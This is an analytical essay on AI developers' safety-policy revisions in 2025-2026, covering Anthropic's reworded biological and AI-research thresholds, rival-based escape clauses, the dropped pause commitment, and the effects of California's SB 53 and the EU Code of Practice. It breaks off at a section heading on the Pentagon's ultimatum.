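In its version 3.0 announcement, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biological risk. Its models know enough biology to pass most quick and easy tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that their risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high, because a person may answer every question about a laboratory method correctly and still be unable to carry it out. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

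Quick tests are most useful while models fail them, because a model that lacks basic knowledge is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. Once nearly every model passes, passing is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. If a dangerous model would pass with probability 0.99 and a harmless one with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a pass raises a 50% chance that the model is dangerous to about 52%.

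Someone then has to decide what the developer should do when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, so uncertainty triggered the safeguards. If a developer has to act only after someone proves that a model has crossed the threshold, it can go without the safeguards while the question is unsettled. A developer that has learned its tests are inconclusive might pay for better ones, or set an earlier threshold that is easier to recognise. Under commercial pressure, it would be tempted to cite the same weakness as a reason to shift the burden of proof away from itself.

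Anthropic chose caution with Opus 4, and later said it had been able to implement ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs". That choice is creditable, but it does not show what the company would do when caution is expensive. Uncertainty about a higher threshold would be a harder test of its policy, because Anthropic thinks the safeguards for higher levels may be impossible without collective action.

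### Rewording the biological threshold

On 26 May 2026, version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had set this threshold at models that could significantly help actors such as expert-backed teams make and use weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and version 3.1 kept that wording. To reach the new threshold, a model must be able to replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team using the model must be able to complete the whole process, from design to deployment, without the leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred.

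Two days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8. The model's *System Card* (2026) printed the two wordings side by side and called the change a clarification of what the company had always intended. It argued that earlier models fell below the new threshold for the same reasons the company had placed them below the old one.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card* (2026) described the new threshold as strictly harder to cross and called the change a weakening. He argued that a well-funded state programme might succeed with second-tier virologists, and that a model could be dangerous without helping at every stage. He could see why someone might adopt the new position, but he objected to calling it a clarification.

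His criticism of the narrower definition of help is strong, but the new threshold is not harder to cross in every case. Anthropic also lowered the level of harm that counts, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable or worse. A model that could replace a specialist in designing a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold and could fall below the old one. The revision weakens the policy for models that give substantial but partial help, and tightens it for some models that can do a specialist's whole job.

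An improved definition would identify the obstacle that matters and suggest a way to test for it. The new wording partly does this by describing the team, its resources and the expertise it lacks. Testers could compare a team that has the model with one that has a leading specialist. A commercially convenient definition would exclude partial help just as models became good at giving it, and the requirement that help cover the whole process could do this. The most useful evidence would be separate assessments of each new model under the old and new wordings, published for as long as the results might differ.

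Another review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, questioned Anthropic's decision to skip some new evaluations on the grounds that Opus 4.8 was less capable overall than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 had done better than Mythos Preview on two chemical and biological tests, and the threshold had changed. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic relied mostly on exercises in which people worked with that later model. It concluded that the model could not replace the specialists, mainly because it fell short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and reliable technical guidance. Such exercises address the new question more directly than a quiz, but outsiders cannot easily repeat them.

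Anthropic also had less reason to avoid this threshold than its wording suggests. If a model crosses it, the company must extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and share policy recommendations with governments. The much stricter security for such models is only a recommendation Anthropic makes to the industry. Wider screening might inconvenience paying biologists, but crossing the threshold would not by itself stop a launch, so commercial pressure is a weaker explanation here than it would be for a clause that could stop one.

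### Defining when AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic had a similar problem with its thresholds for AI research. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic did much of this work without declaring the threshold crossed, because it had already promised sabotage risk reports for its stronger models and published one for Opus 4.6 that day.

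Two weeks later, version 3.0 no longer used the entry-level researcher as a threshold. An improved replacement would have required safeguards at an earlier point that is easier to recognise, while a convenient one would have made them much harder to trigger. Anthropic did some of both. It began to require reporting on sabotage risk once it was merely plausible that a model could do serious damage, but it tied its main threshold for AI research to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

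In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that this ambiguous wording refers to the progress of AI systems, not the productivity of researchers. The company explained that doubling research effort need not double the pace of progress. For example, if progress grew with the square root of research effort, doubling researchers' productivity would speed it up by only 41%, and productivity would have to quadruple to double the pace.

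The meaning Anthropic chose makes the threshold harder to reach, as a convenient one would, but there is good evidence that Anthropic did not invent it for the occasion. In version 2.2, Anthropic had already defined its higher AI research threshold by overall progress. It estimated that effective training compute, which combines computing power with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year, so fitting two years' progress into one would mean roughly a 1,000-fold increase. Version 3.1 also added that models would cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

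Besides settling an ambiguity, version 3.1 required Anthropic to compare progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, rather than with the record of 2018 to 2024. The company said on its updates page that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes". The new comparison could make the threshold easier to cross, because AI might double the rate of progress expected without it even if progress looked no faster than before.

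Anthropic closed off this possibility in July, in version 3.4. Suppose the effective scale of models normally grows 9-fold each year, but a chip shortage would cut this to 3-fold without help from AI. If AI tools keep growth at 9-fold, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, because two years of tripling also give 9-fold growth. This would have met the April condition on speed. The July text also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant AI help. If that rate was 9-fold a year, effective scale would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

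Anthropic's reason was that AI which only offsets a slowdown may keep progress steady, whereas the threshold is meant to detect AI that makes AI research keep accelerating. This aim is coherent, and a definition that captured it better would be an improvement. But the narrower definition also leaves out a company that already gets half its progress from AI, and such a company might need stronger safeguards whether or not progress is accelerating. A definition chosen for commercial convenience would have the same gap, and it would also depend on quantities that outsiders cannot check. Both the April and July versions require an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, and the company holds most of the data for that estimate.

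This definition matters more commercially than the biological one because Anthropic uses it to identify "highly capable" models. Anthropic has promised that if it has such a model and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. GovAI explains that crossing the threshold also commits the company to pursue relevant goals in its published safety roadmap. A narrower definition postpones these obligations, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to prefer one.

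## Rivals' launches and the case against unilateral promises

A rival's launch can give a developer both a safety reason and a commercial reason to drop a promise. The safety reason depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that already posed by other developers' models. Anthropic relied on this argument when it gave up its commitment to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI had allowed for it ten months earlier.

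### One launch, two reasons to give way

Suppose a developer has a model that could help people build biological weapons, and its safeguards need another three months of work. If no similar model existed, releasing it unprotected would add 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. A rival then releases a comparable model with no safeguards, which already helps three quarters of the attackers who would have used the developer's model. Releasing the developer's model unprotected would now add only 0.2 points. The rival's launch also raises the share of customers the developer would lose for each month of delay from 1% to 4%.

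| Invented figures | Before the rival's launch | After the rival's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk an unprotected release would add | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Risk avoided by waiting three months | 0.2 points | 0.05 points |
| Customers lost by waiting three months | 3% | 12% |
| Risk avoided for each 1% of customers lost | 0.067 points | 0.004 points |

The developer now avoids only a sixteenth as much risk for each customer it loses, because keeping its promise prevents a quarter as much risk and drives away four times as many customers. If the developer drops the promise the next day, an outsider cannot tell which change persuaded it, and the developer can truthfully cite the smaller safety benefit without mentioning the greater loss of customers.

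Some rivals' launches would separate the effect of marginal risk from that of commercial pressure. A well-protected rival model takes customers without helping attackers, so a developer that loosens its safeguards in response cannot justify the change by citing lower marginal risk. If a research group gives away an unprotected model that few businesses want, the developer's marginal risk falls but its sales hardly change.

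### When every developer makes the same argument

Marginal risk measures only what would change if one developer held back alone, not the effect of all developers holding back.

Suppose two companies have similar unprotected models. Either model alone would add 0.8 points of yearly risk, and the two together would add 1.0, because most attackers could use either one. Each company can correctly report that, given the other's release, its own adds only 0.2 points. Those figures sum to 0.4, so neither company counts the other 0.6 points, which come from attackers whom either model would help.

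The argument can also bring about the situation it describes. Suppose each of two companies would accept up to 0.5 points of added risk in return for the benefits of a release. For either company, dropping safeguards would add 0.8 points if the other kept its own, but only 0.2 points if the other had dropped them. Each company therefore does what the other does, so it is stable for both to keep their safeguards and also for both to drop them. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

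What each company does then depends on what it expects of the other. Let q be the probability that the rival will release its model unprotected. The expected risk from the company's own unprotected release is:

0.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.6q

This falls below 0.5 points once q is above one half. If commercial losses lead the company to accept 0.6 points instead, it will abandon the promise once q is above one third. A company under pressure therefore needs less evidence about its rivals before it abandons a promise, and the evidence it cites can still be real.

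A company that credibly promises to keep its safeguards whatever happens gives rivals a reason to lower their estimates of q, and withdrawing the promise gives them a reason to raise those estimates. An analysis of the marginal risk of one release leaves this effect out. The effect matters only if some rivals would respond to it, because a rival that intends to release an unprotected model anyway is not playing an assurance game.

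The estimate of marginal risk may also be wrong. In the first example, the developer believed that the rival's model already helped three quarters of the attackers. If that model fails at the hardest step of making a weapon, it may help only a quarter of them, in which case the developer's release would add 0.6 points, three times the estimate. The rival might also add safeguards a month later, leaving the developer's model as the only one without them. The developer has to judge this from outside the rival company, and it has a commercial reason to think the rival's model is dangerous.

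### Escape clauses before 2026

Developers were making exceptions for rivals' behaviour well before 2026. According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic greatly broadened the exception. Under the new version, it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

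OpenAI added a similar clause to version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It set four conditions for doing so:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
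- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition for outsiders, because it would show them when OpenAI had used the clause and let them ask for its evidence. The other conditions leave a lot to the company's judgment. OpenAI gives no figure for a meaningful increase in risk, so it would have to decide whether 0.2 points was too much. It could also easily be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leadership makes the final decision.

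GovAI criticises Anthropic's escape clause for creating an incentive to argue that the marginal increase in risk is small even when it isn't. OpenAI's clause has the same weakness. None of the clause's conditions would show whether OpenAI would have made the same adjustment if the rival had taken no customers.

Version 2 was still in place in early December 2026. OpenAI's published reasons for its planned rewrite do not include a rival's release without safeguards, so OpenAI does not appear to be invoking this clause. It could still use the rewrite to change the clause's conditions.

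### What replaced Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the commitment to pause. As GovAI explains, the company used to start from strict safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from less demanding safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

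The default matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. OpenAI's clause keeps the strict requirements in place until OpenAI confirms that the risk landscape has changed. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the stricter commitments apply only once the company has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack enough information.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever rivals do. But it now only recommends, for the industry as a whole, protection against theft by state-level attackers, which is roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It also no longer promises to make a written case that it has reduced the risks of models that automate AI research, although it recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety.

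Anthropic replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap is a public list of safety goals, such as research into unusually strong security and central records of all critical AI development. The company describes these as goals rather than "hard commitments". It will grade its progress publicly and try not to make goals easier just because it cannot meet them.

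Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it covers its public models and any internal ones that could pose significant additional risks, and explains whether their benefits justify the dangers. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk that already exists. Without that promise, a developer could keep reporting small additions while the total risk became very large.

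If Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and goes ahead partly because other developers would impose much of that risk anyway, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

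These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use marginal risk as a quick excuse. But they do not require it to estimate what would happen if every developer used the same argument. They also give it an incentive to conclude that the industry's risk is not yet high, since the extra steps would then not apply.

### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 describes when Anthropic would still delay a model. Anthropic promises to hold back a "highly capable" model while the company is clearly ahead, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its lead would shrink as it waited, so a company six months ahead would have to delay a model by at most about six months and would never have to fall behind.

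Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It would then wait until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs. The promise would not apply if even one competitor fell short of that standard. If there were four competitors and each independently had a 70% chance of meeting it, the chance that all four would do so is only 24%.

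Under the last commitment, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

These terms follow the logic of marginal risk. Anthropic would wait when waiting might make the world safer, and would continue when a less careful company would take its place. They also limit what it can lose to competitors, so this appendix could have been written by a company that had changed its mind about the value of pausing alone or by one that wanted to protect its market position. The promise to delay while ahead is modest evidence for learning, because Anthropic could lose sales and part of its lead by keeping it.

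### The reasons for version 3.0

Anthropic gave three reasons for the new structure in its announcement. First, its tests were inconclusive, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Second, governments had moved slowly and had come to prioritize competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards the most dangerous models would need. As an example, Anthropic cited RAND's view that Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

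Anthropic said it could have escaped the problem by defining its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. That option would have appealed to a company that wanted only to avoid a costly pause, because most of those safeguards were still undefined and few outsiders would have noticed a low standard. Anthropic instead made a change that was certain to attract criticism.

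Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, puts more weight on flaws in the old policy's design. He considers the lack of strong regulation disappointing but already familiar by February 2026. In his account, Anthropic set the old policy's targets according to what would make risk low, without considering whether it could reach them. The ASL-3 target for resisting jailbreaks was hard but achievable, and it got many departments working together. Anthropic probably could not have met the higher targets in time without pausing, perhaps for years, so those targets gave staff little to work towards. GovAI reports a related complaint that the threat of a pause gave the company an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed.

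These design lessons do not explain the whole change. Anthropic could have added achievable goals while keeping the pause as a last resort. Karnofsky thinks two sets of targets would have left staff unsure which to pursue. He also thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would probably have done little good, because some companies close behind the leaders would have treated it as an opportunity. The decision to drop the pause depends more on this claim about rivals than on any flaw in the targets.

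Anthropic's Jared Kaplan made the same claim more bluntly to *TIME*. According to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), which carries CNN's reporting, he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His first remark is an argument about safety, that a pause by Anthropic would add no benefit. The second could refer either to the danger from competitors' models or to the business Anthropic would lose to those competitors.

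Some news reports made the commercial reason sound more official than it was. CP24 reported that Anthropic's announcement had said the old policy's shortcomings could hinder the company's ability to compete in a growing market, but the announcement contains no such statement. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026) reported that the company, in a statement to *Business Insider*, had attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Those words appear to be *Business Insider*'s own, so they are poor evidence that Anthropic admitted a commercial motive. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* said only that the pace of AI and uncertainties in the field had always required the company to "rapidly iterate and improve the policy".

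The table sorts the reasons by what Anthropic could have learned and shows which ones also fit commercial pressure.

| Reason | Where it appears | What the company would have learned about | Does it also fit pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold | Announcement | Feasibility | Yes, because unresolved doubt could have forced a pause |
| Governments have acted slowly | Announcement | Rivals and governments | Yes, because a careful company loses more when no law restrains its rivals |
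| One company may be unable to build the strictest safeguards | Announcement; Karnofsky | Feasibility | Yes, because the old policy would then have required a pause |
| If careful developers pause, careless ones set the pace | Policy text; Kaplan | Rivals and governments | Yes, because the same rivals would take customers |
| Detailed lists of future safeguards are too rigid | Policy text | Policy design | Barely, because the company could have replaced the lists and kept the pause |
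| The threat of a pause discourages the company from declaring a threshold crossed | GovAI's account of the reasoning | Policy design | Yes, because the incentive exists only if a pause is costly |
| "Heightened competition" | *Business Insider*, according to Firstpost | Rivals and governments, if it refers to risk | Yes, and this is the more natural reading |

Anthropic's case for dropping the pause depends mostly on its argument about rivals, which is the hardest of its arguments to distinguish from commercial pressure. Anthropic did not claim that its models had turned out to be less dangerous than it expected. Finding that a safeguard is infeasible does not by itself justify dropping the pause, because the pause was meant for the case in which a model was ready and its safeguards were not. Slow governments and inconclusive tests do not justify dropping it either, unless, as the argument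 about rivals holds, pausing alone does little good or some harm.

Anthropic faced other commercial pressures. A funding round that month valued the company at $380 billion, and in the week of the revision the Pentagon threatened to cancel a contract unless Anthropic relaxed its limits on military use. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Overhauls Core Tenet of Its Safety Policy*, a spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that the new policy was unrelated to the Pentagon negotiations.

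### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's board could legitimately change the policy, and since 2024 the escape clause had made the commitment depend partly on what rivals did. But GovAI says Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding, and failed to correct people who understood it that way. Some of them have lost trust in its other commitments. A company gains credibility from a promise that seems firm, so it is reasonable to hold it to the impression it allowed as well as to the policy's written terms.

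Critics have a stronger point about the timing. The old escape clause already covered much of the situation Anthropic feared. Instead of removing its promise based on a forecast, Anthropic could have kept it until a rival actually passed one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards, then lowered its own safeguards and made its case to the government.

GovAI defends Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, falling behind its rivals. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to understate marginal risk. Or it could have dropped the commitment openly and added other measures. GovAI prefers the last option because it thinks an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not follow. GovAI initially reacted negatively to the decision,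 and it still worries that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

Anthropic could also have kept the promise and let an independent body decide whether rivals' conduct justified an exception. That would have reduced the incentive GovAI describes, but the body would have needed confidential information about several companies. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist even to review its own Risk Reports.

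GovAI also suggests commitments that are compatible with the argument about rivals, such as minimum staffing or investment for the roadmap's safety goals. A company can promise to fund a security team without falling far behind its rivals. Version 3.0 contains no such minimum, which is some evidence that Anthropic wanted more freedom than its argument against pausing unilaterally required, though it may have wanted that freedom to move staff between safety projects as well as to save money.

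The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, attributed the change more directly to commercial motives. It wrote in *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, part of its newsletter, that AI companies were progressively weakening their commitments "as profit incentives grow", and that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing AI systems they judged highly dangerous. Promises have weakened as profits have grown, but the models' capabilities and the companies' experience with their policies have grown too, so the trend also fits learning.

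Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, called the revision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". According to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she thinks Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" for marketing and dropped it when it stopped serving the company's interests. If she is right, Anthropic had little reason to require reports that admit when its products pose significant risks. But such reports would hurt a company much less than a pause, and it could accept some embarrassment to avoid the larger loss.

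### What the forecast about rivals has to explain

Anthropic's argument depends on the assumption that rivals would not follow if it held back, but its own announcement contains evidence against this. Within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, which Anthropic counts among the policy's successes. Publishing a framework is much easier than stopping training a model, so this does not show that rivals would have copied a pause, but it does show that they pay attention to what Anthropic promises. GovAI fears that they will now weaken their own policies as Anthropic did, without adopting the new reports.

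If Anthropic believes that only common rules can solve the problem, it should be working hard to get them. CP24 reported that it had recently given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. GovAI nevertheless thought Anthropic's advocacy fell short of what its own argument implied. In October 2026, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal AI bill not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Support for regulation is weak evidence of motive in any case, since a company that wants to be careful without losing customers gains from rules that bind its competitors.

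The forecast looked less secure by the autumn. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI labs, within nine hours of one another, endorsed slower development even if it reduced growth. In the assurance game, statements like these should lower each company's estimate that the others will race ahead, if it believes them.

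They would not be enough to activate the appendix, which requires strong evidence of safety measures, not just of good intentions. Anthropic has since delayed pre-training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). So the company was willing to slow down in a case where its policy no longer promised that it would. By early December, though, it had not restored the commitment to pause.

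## Deadlines from regulators, government customers and investors

A developer may revise its safety policy because of a deadline, even when neither its own models nor its rivals' have changed. For example, a law is about to take effect, a government customer demands an answer by Friday, or investors are about to put in money. Staff reread clauses they had left alone for months and may find real flaws. But the policy's wording may also affect whether the developer is fined, loses the customer or gets the funding. Outsiders see only that the text changed close to the deadline.

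A legal deadline, unlike a test result, provides no evidence about danger. California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect 94 days later, on 1 January 2026. A company that dropped a clause from its safety policy in late December could have learned, while reviewing the policy before the deadline, that the clause was badly drafted. It would need separate evidence to support a claim that it had discovered something about biological weapons.

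### Duties to explain a revision

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act also places duties on developers of the most advanced models, which they can meet by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers frameworks.

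The European duties began in August 2025. But the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for another year (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Its powers to do so began on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Routine review | At least once a year | Every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner if something may have materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it |
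| Explanation of a change | A justification for each material modification | A changelog for every update, covering how and why the framework changed |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office, which sees the framework without redactions |
| Time limit | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, including breaches of the company's own framework | The higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, for breaches of the AI Act |

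California's time limit allows a company to change a clause, launch a model and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If SB 53 had applied, the company could have waited until 22 days after the launch to publish its reasons. It might not have had to publish them at all, because the law requires reasons only for a "material modification", which, as Zhu points out, it does not define, and Anthropic had called the change minor. Anthropic's current policy is stricter than the law on timing, because it requires the company to publish new text by the day the text takes effect.

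A justification under SB 53 is slightly better evidence of learning than an ordinary announcement. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company that had learned something would say so 90% of the time, and a company under commercial pressure would make the same claim 70% of the time without the ban and 50% with it. Someone who began with even odds should then put the probability of learning at 64% instead of 56%. The gain is small because a company can give one true reason and leave out another.

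The Code requires a company to record in each assessment any failure to follow its framework, and the reason for it, which is potentially more useful. For the insider exemption, such a record could show whether Anthropic's security had met the old standard before the company changed that standard. Outsiders may never see these records, though, because companies' duty under the Code is to share frameworks and updates with the AI Office. A company must also confirm its framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, which ties the paperwork to launches.

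### When precise promises become a legal risk

SB 53 lets each company choose most of its own promises and makes it liable for breaking them. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, even if its behavior doesn't change.

Anthropic once finished a three-monthly evaluation three days late. SB 53 did not yet exist, so the company could admit the delay in a changelog without legal consequences under that law. Now, if a framework covered by the law promised tests every three months, such a delay could count as a violation. A lawyer might therefore replace "every three months" with "regularly". If staff kept testing every three months, the new wording would reflect no new learning about risk and gain the company no time on its rivals, but outsiders could no longer tell when a test was late.

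Legal exposure is thus a third explanation for a weakened clause, alongside commercial pressure and learning about risk. Fines cost money too, but under commercial pressure a company loses money by doing what it promised, for example by delaying a launch. Legal exposure comes from having put the promise in an enforceable form, and keeping that promise may cost almost nothing. The company's lawyers would still want the precise wording removed if a donor covered every sale lost through caution, but they would have much less reason to object to it if California repealed the law.

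The two motives should also affect different clauses. Lawyers worried about liability would remove dates, numbers and the word "will" from promises that are easy to keep as well as hard ones, and the company might not change what it does. Commercial pressure should mostly affect promises that delay launches or use staff and computing power, and we would expect the company's behavior to change too.

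An analyst who ignores legal exposure may attribute its effects to commercial pressure. In the equation for revisions, R = cI + dS + w, legal exposure is part of w. Suppose that, with everything measured in standard deviations, stakes have a true effect of 0.2 and legal exposure has an effect of 0.5. The two are correlated at 0.6, because new laws apply to companies whose business is growing, and information is unrelated to either. The analyst would estimate the effect of stakes as 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, which is two and a half times its true value.

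California's fines are too small to explain why a company would give up an expensive promise. The maximum is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that the main duties cover. Legislators had cut it from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Only the Attorney General can sue. A company might still fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine. The European maximum is far larger, at €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

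But the Code also limits how vague its signatories can be. They must normally define measurable levels of risk, describe the safeguards each level requires and keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art". Deleting every number to reduce liability in California could cause trouble with EU regulators, so the threat of a European fine may make some clauses more precise.

Vague wording is weak evidence that lawyers intervened, because it was common before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues found it in most of the frameworks they studied in 2025, and noted that what counts as violating one's own framework "remains legally unclear". Given that uncertainty, cautious lawyers might cut more, or they might decide that an imprecise promise is already safe enough.

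### Documents written for the law

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to meet their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is its framework under SB 53 and a public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It shares some definitions with the Preparedness Framework. For example, its middle tier for biological and chemical weapons matches the older document's "High" level. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

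This separation could matter in court, because SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". OpenAI could argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework does not break the law. The argument might fail, since OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on deployment. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, whichever document contains them.

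Having two documents may protect ambitious promises that lawyers would have removed from a single one. It may also let the company drop those promises at little legal risk. Outsiders could tell which is happening only by watching what happens to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is now rewriting.

OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the newer document and determines which ones the company needs. Safety leaders, the general counsel and the chief compliance officer can propose changes, and a board committee reviews material ones. Lawyers could use this process to remove precise promises, but that does not show they have. The law seems to have led OpenAI to add material on harmful manipulation, such as the use of models for election interference, although OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk.

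Anthropic's equivalent is its Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu reports that its changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and that Anthropic has committed to explain material updates within thirty days. But the three earlier versions are no longer on the portal that hosted them, so readers cannot check Anthropic's account of the changes against the old text. Anthropic does publish old versions and marked-up comparisons of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can check changes to that policy more easily than changes to the document written for regulators.

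| Date | Legal step | Revision or new document |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 |
| August 2025 | EU duties begin | xAI's Risk Management Framework, version of 20 August |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | |
| December 2025 | | Anthropic's first Frontier Compliance Framework |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| 24 February 2026 | | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 |
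| 28 May 2026 | | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
| July 2026 | | Fourth version of Anthropic's compliance framework; version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine | |

The timing of the compliance documents closely matches the legal dates, as expected, since they were written to comply with the law. Anthropic's first version appeared the month before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI's appeared 66 days before the Commission gained its powers.

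Regulatory deadlines explain less about the voluntary policies. OpenAI adopted version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which includes an exception for when rivals make unsafe releases, more than three months before the European duties began. Its lawyers could have anticipated those duties, however, since three drafts of the Code had appeared by March 2025, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Anthropic already had a separate document for legal purposes when it dropped its pause commitment in 2026, so liability is a weak explanation for that change.

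xAI has published five versions of its framework and, as Zhu found, no account of any of the four revisions. It signed the Code's safety chapter, which requires a changelog, but it could have given one to the AI Office privately. Its public silence therefore does not show that it broke the Code. SB 53 has since created a public duty to justify material changes. Zhu's collection contains only one revision each from Meta and Microsoft, so even a close match with a legal deadline could easily be a coincidence.

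### The Pentagon's ultimatum

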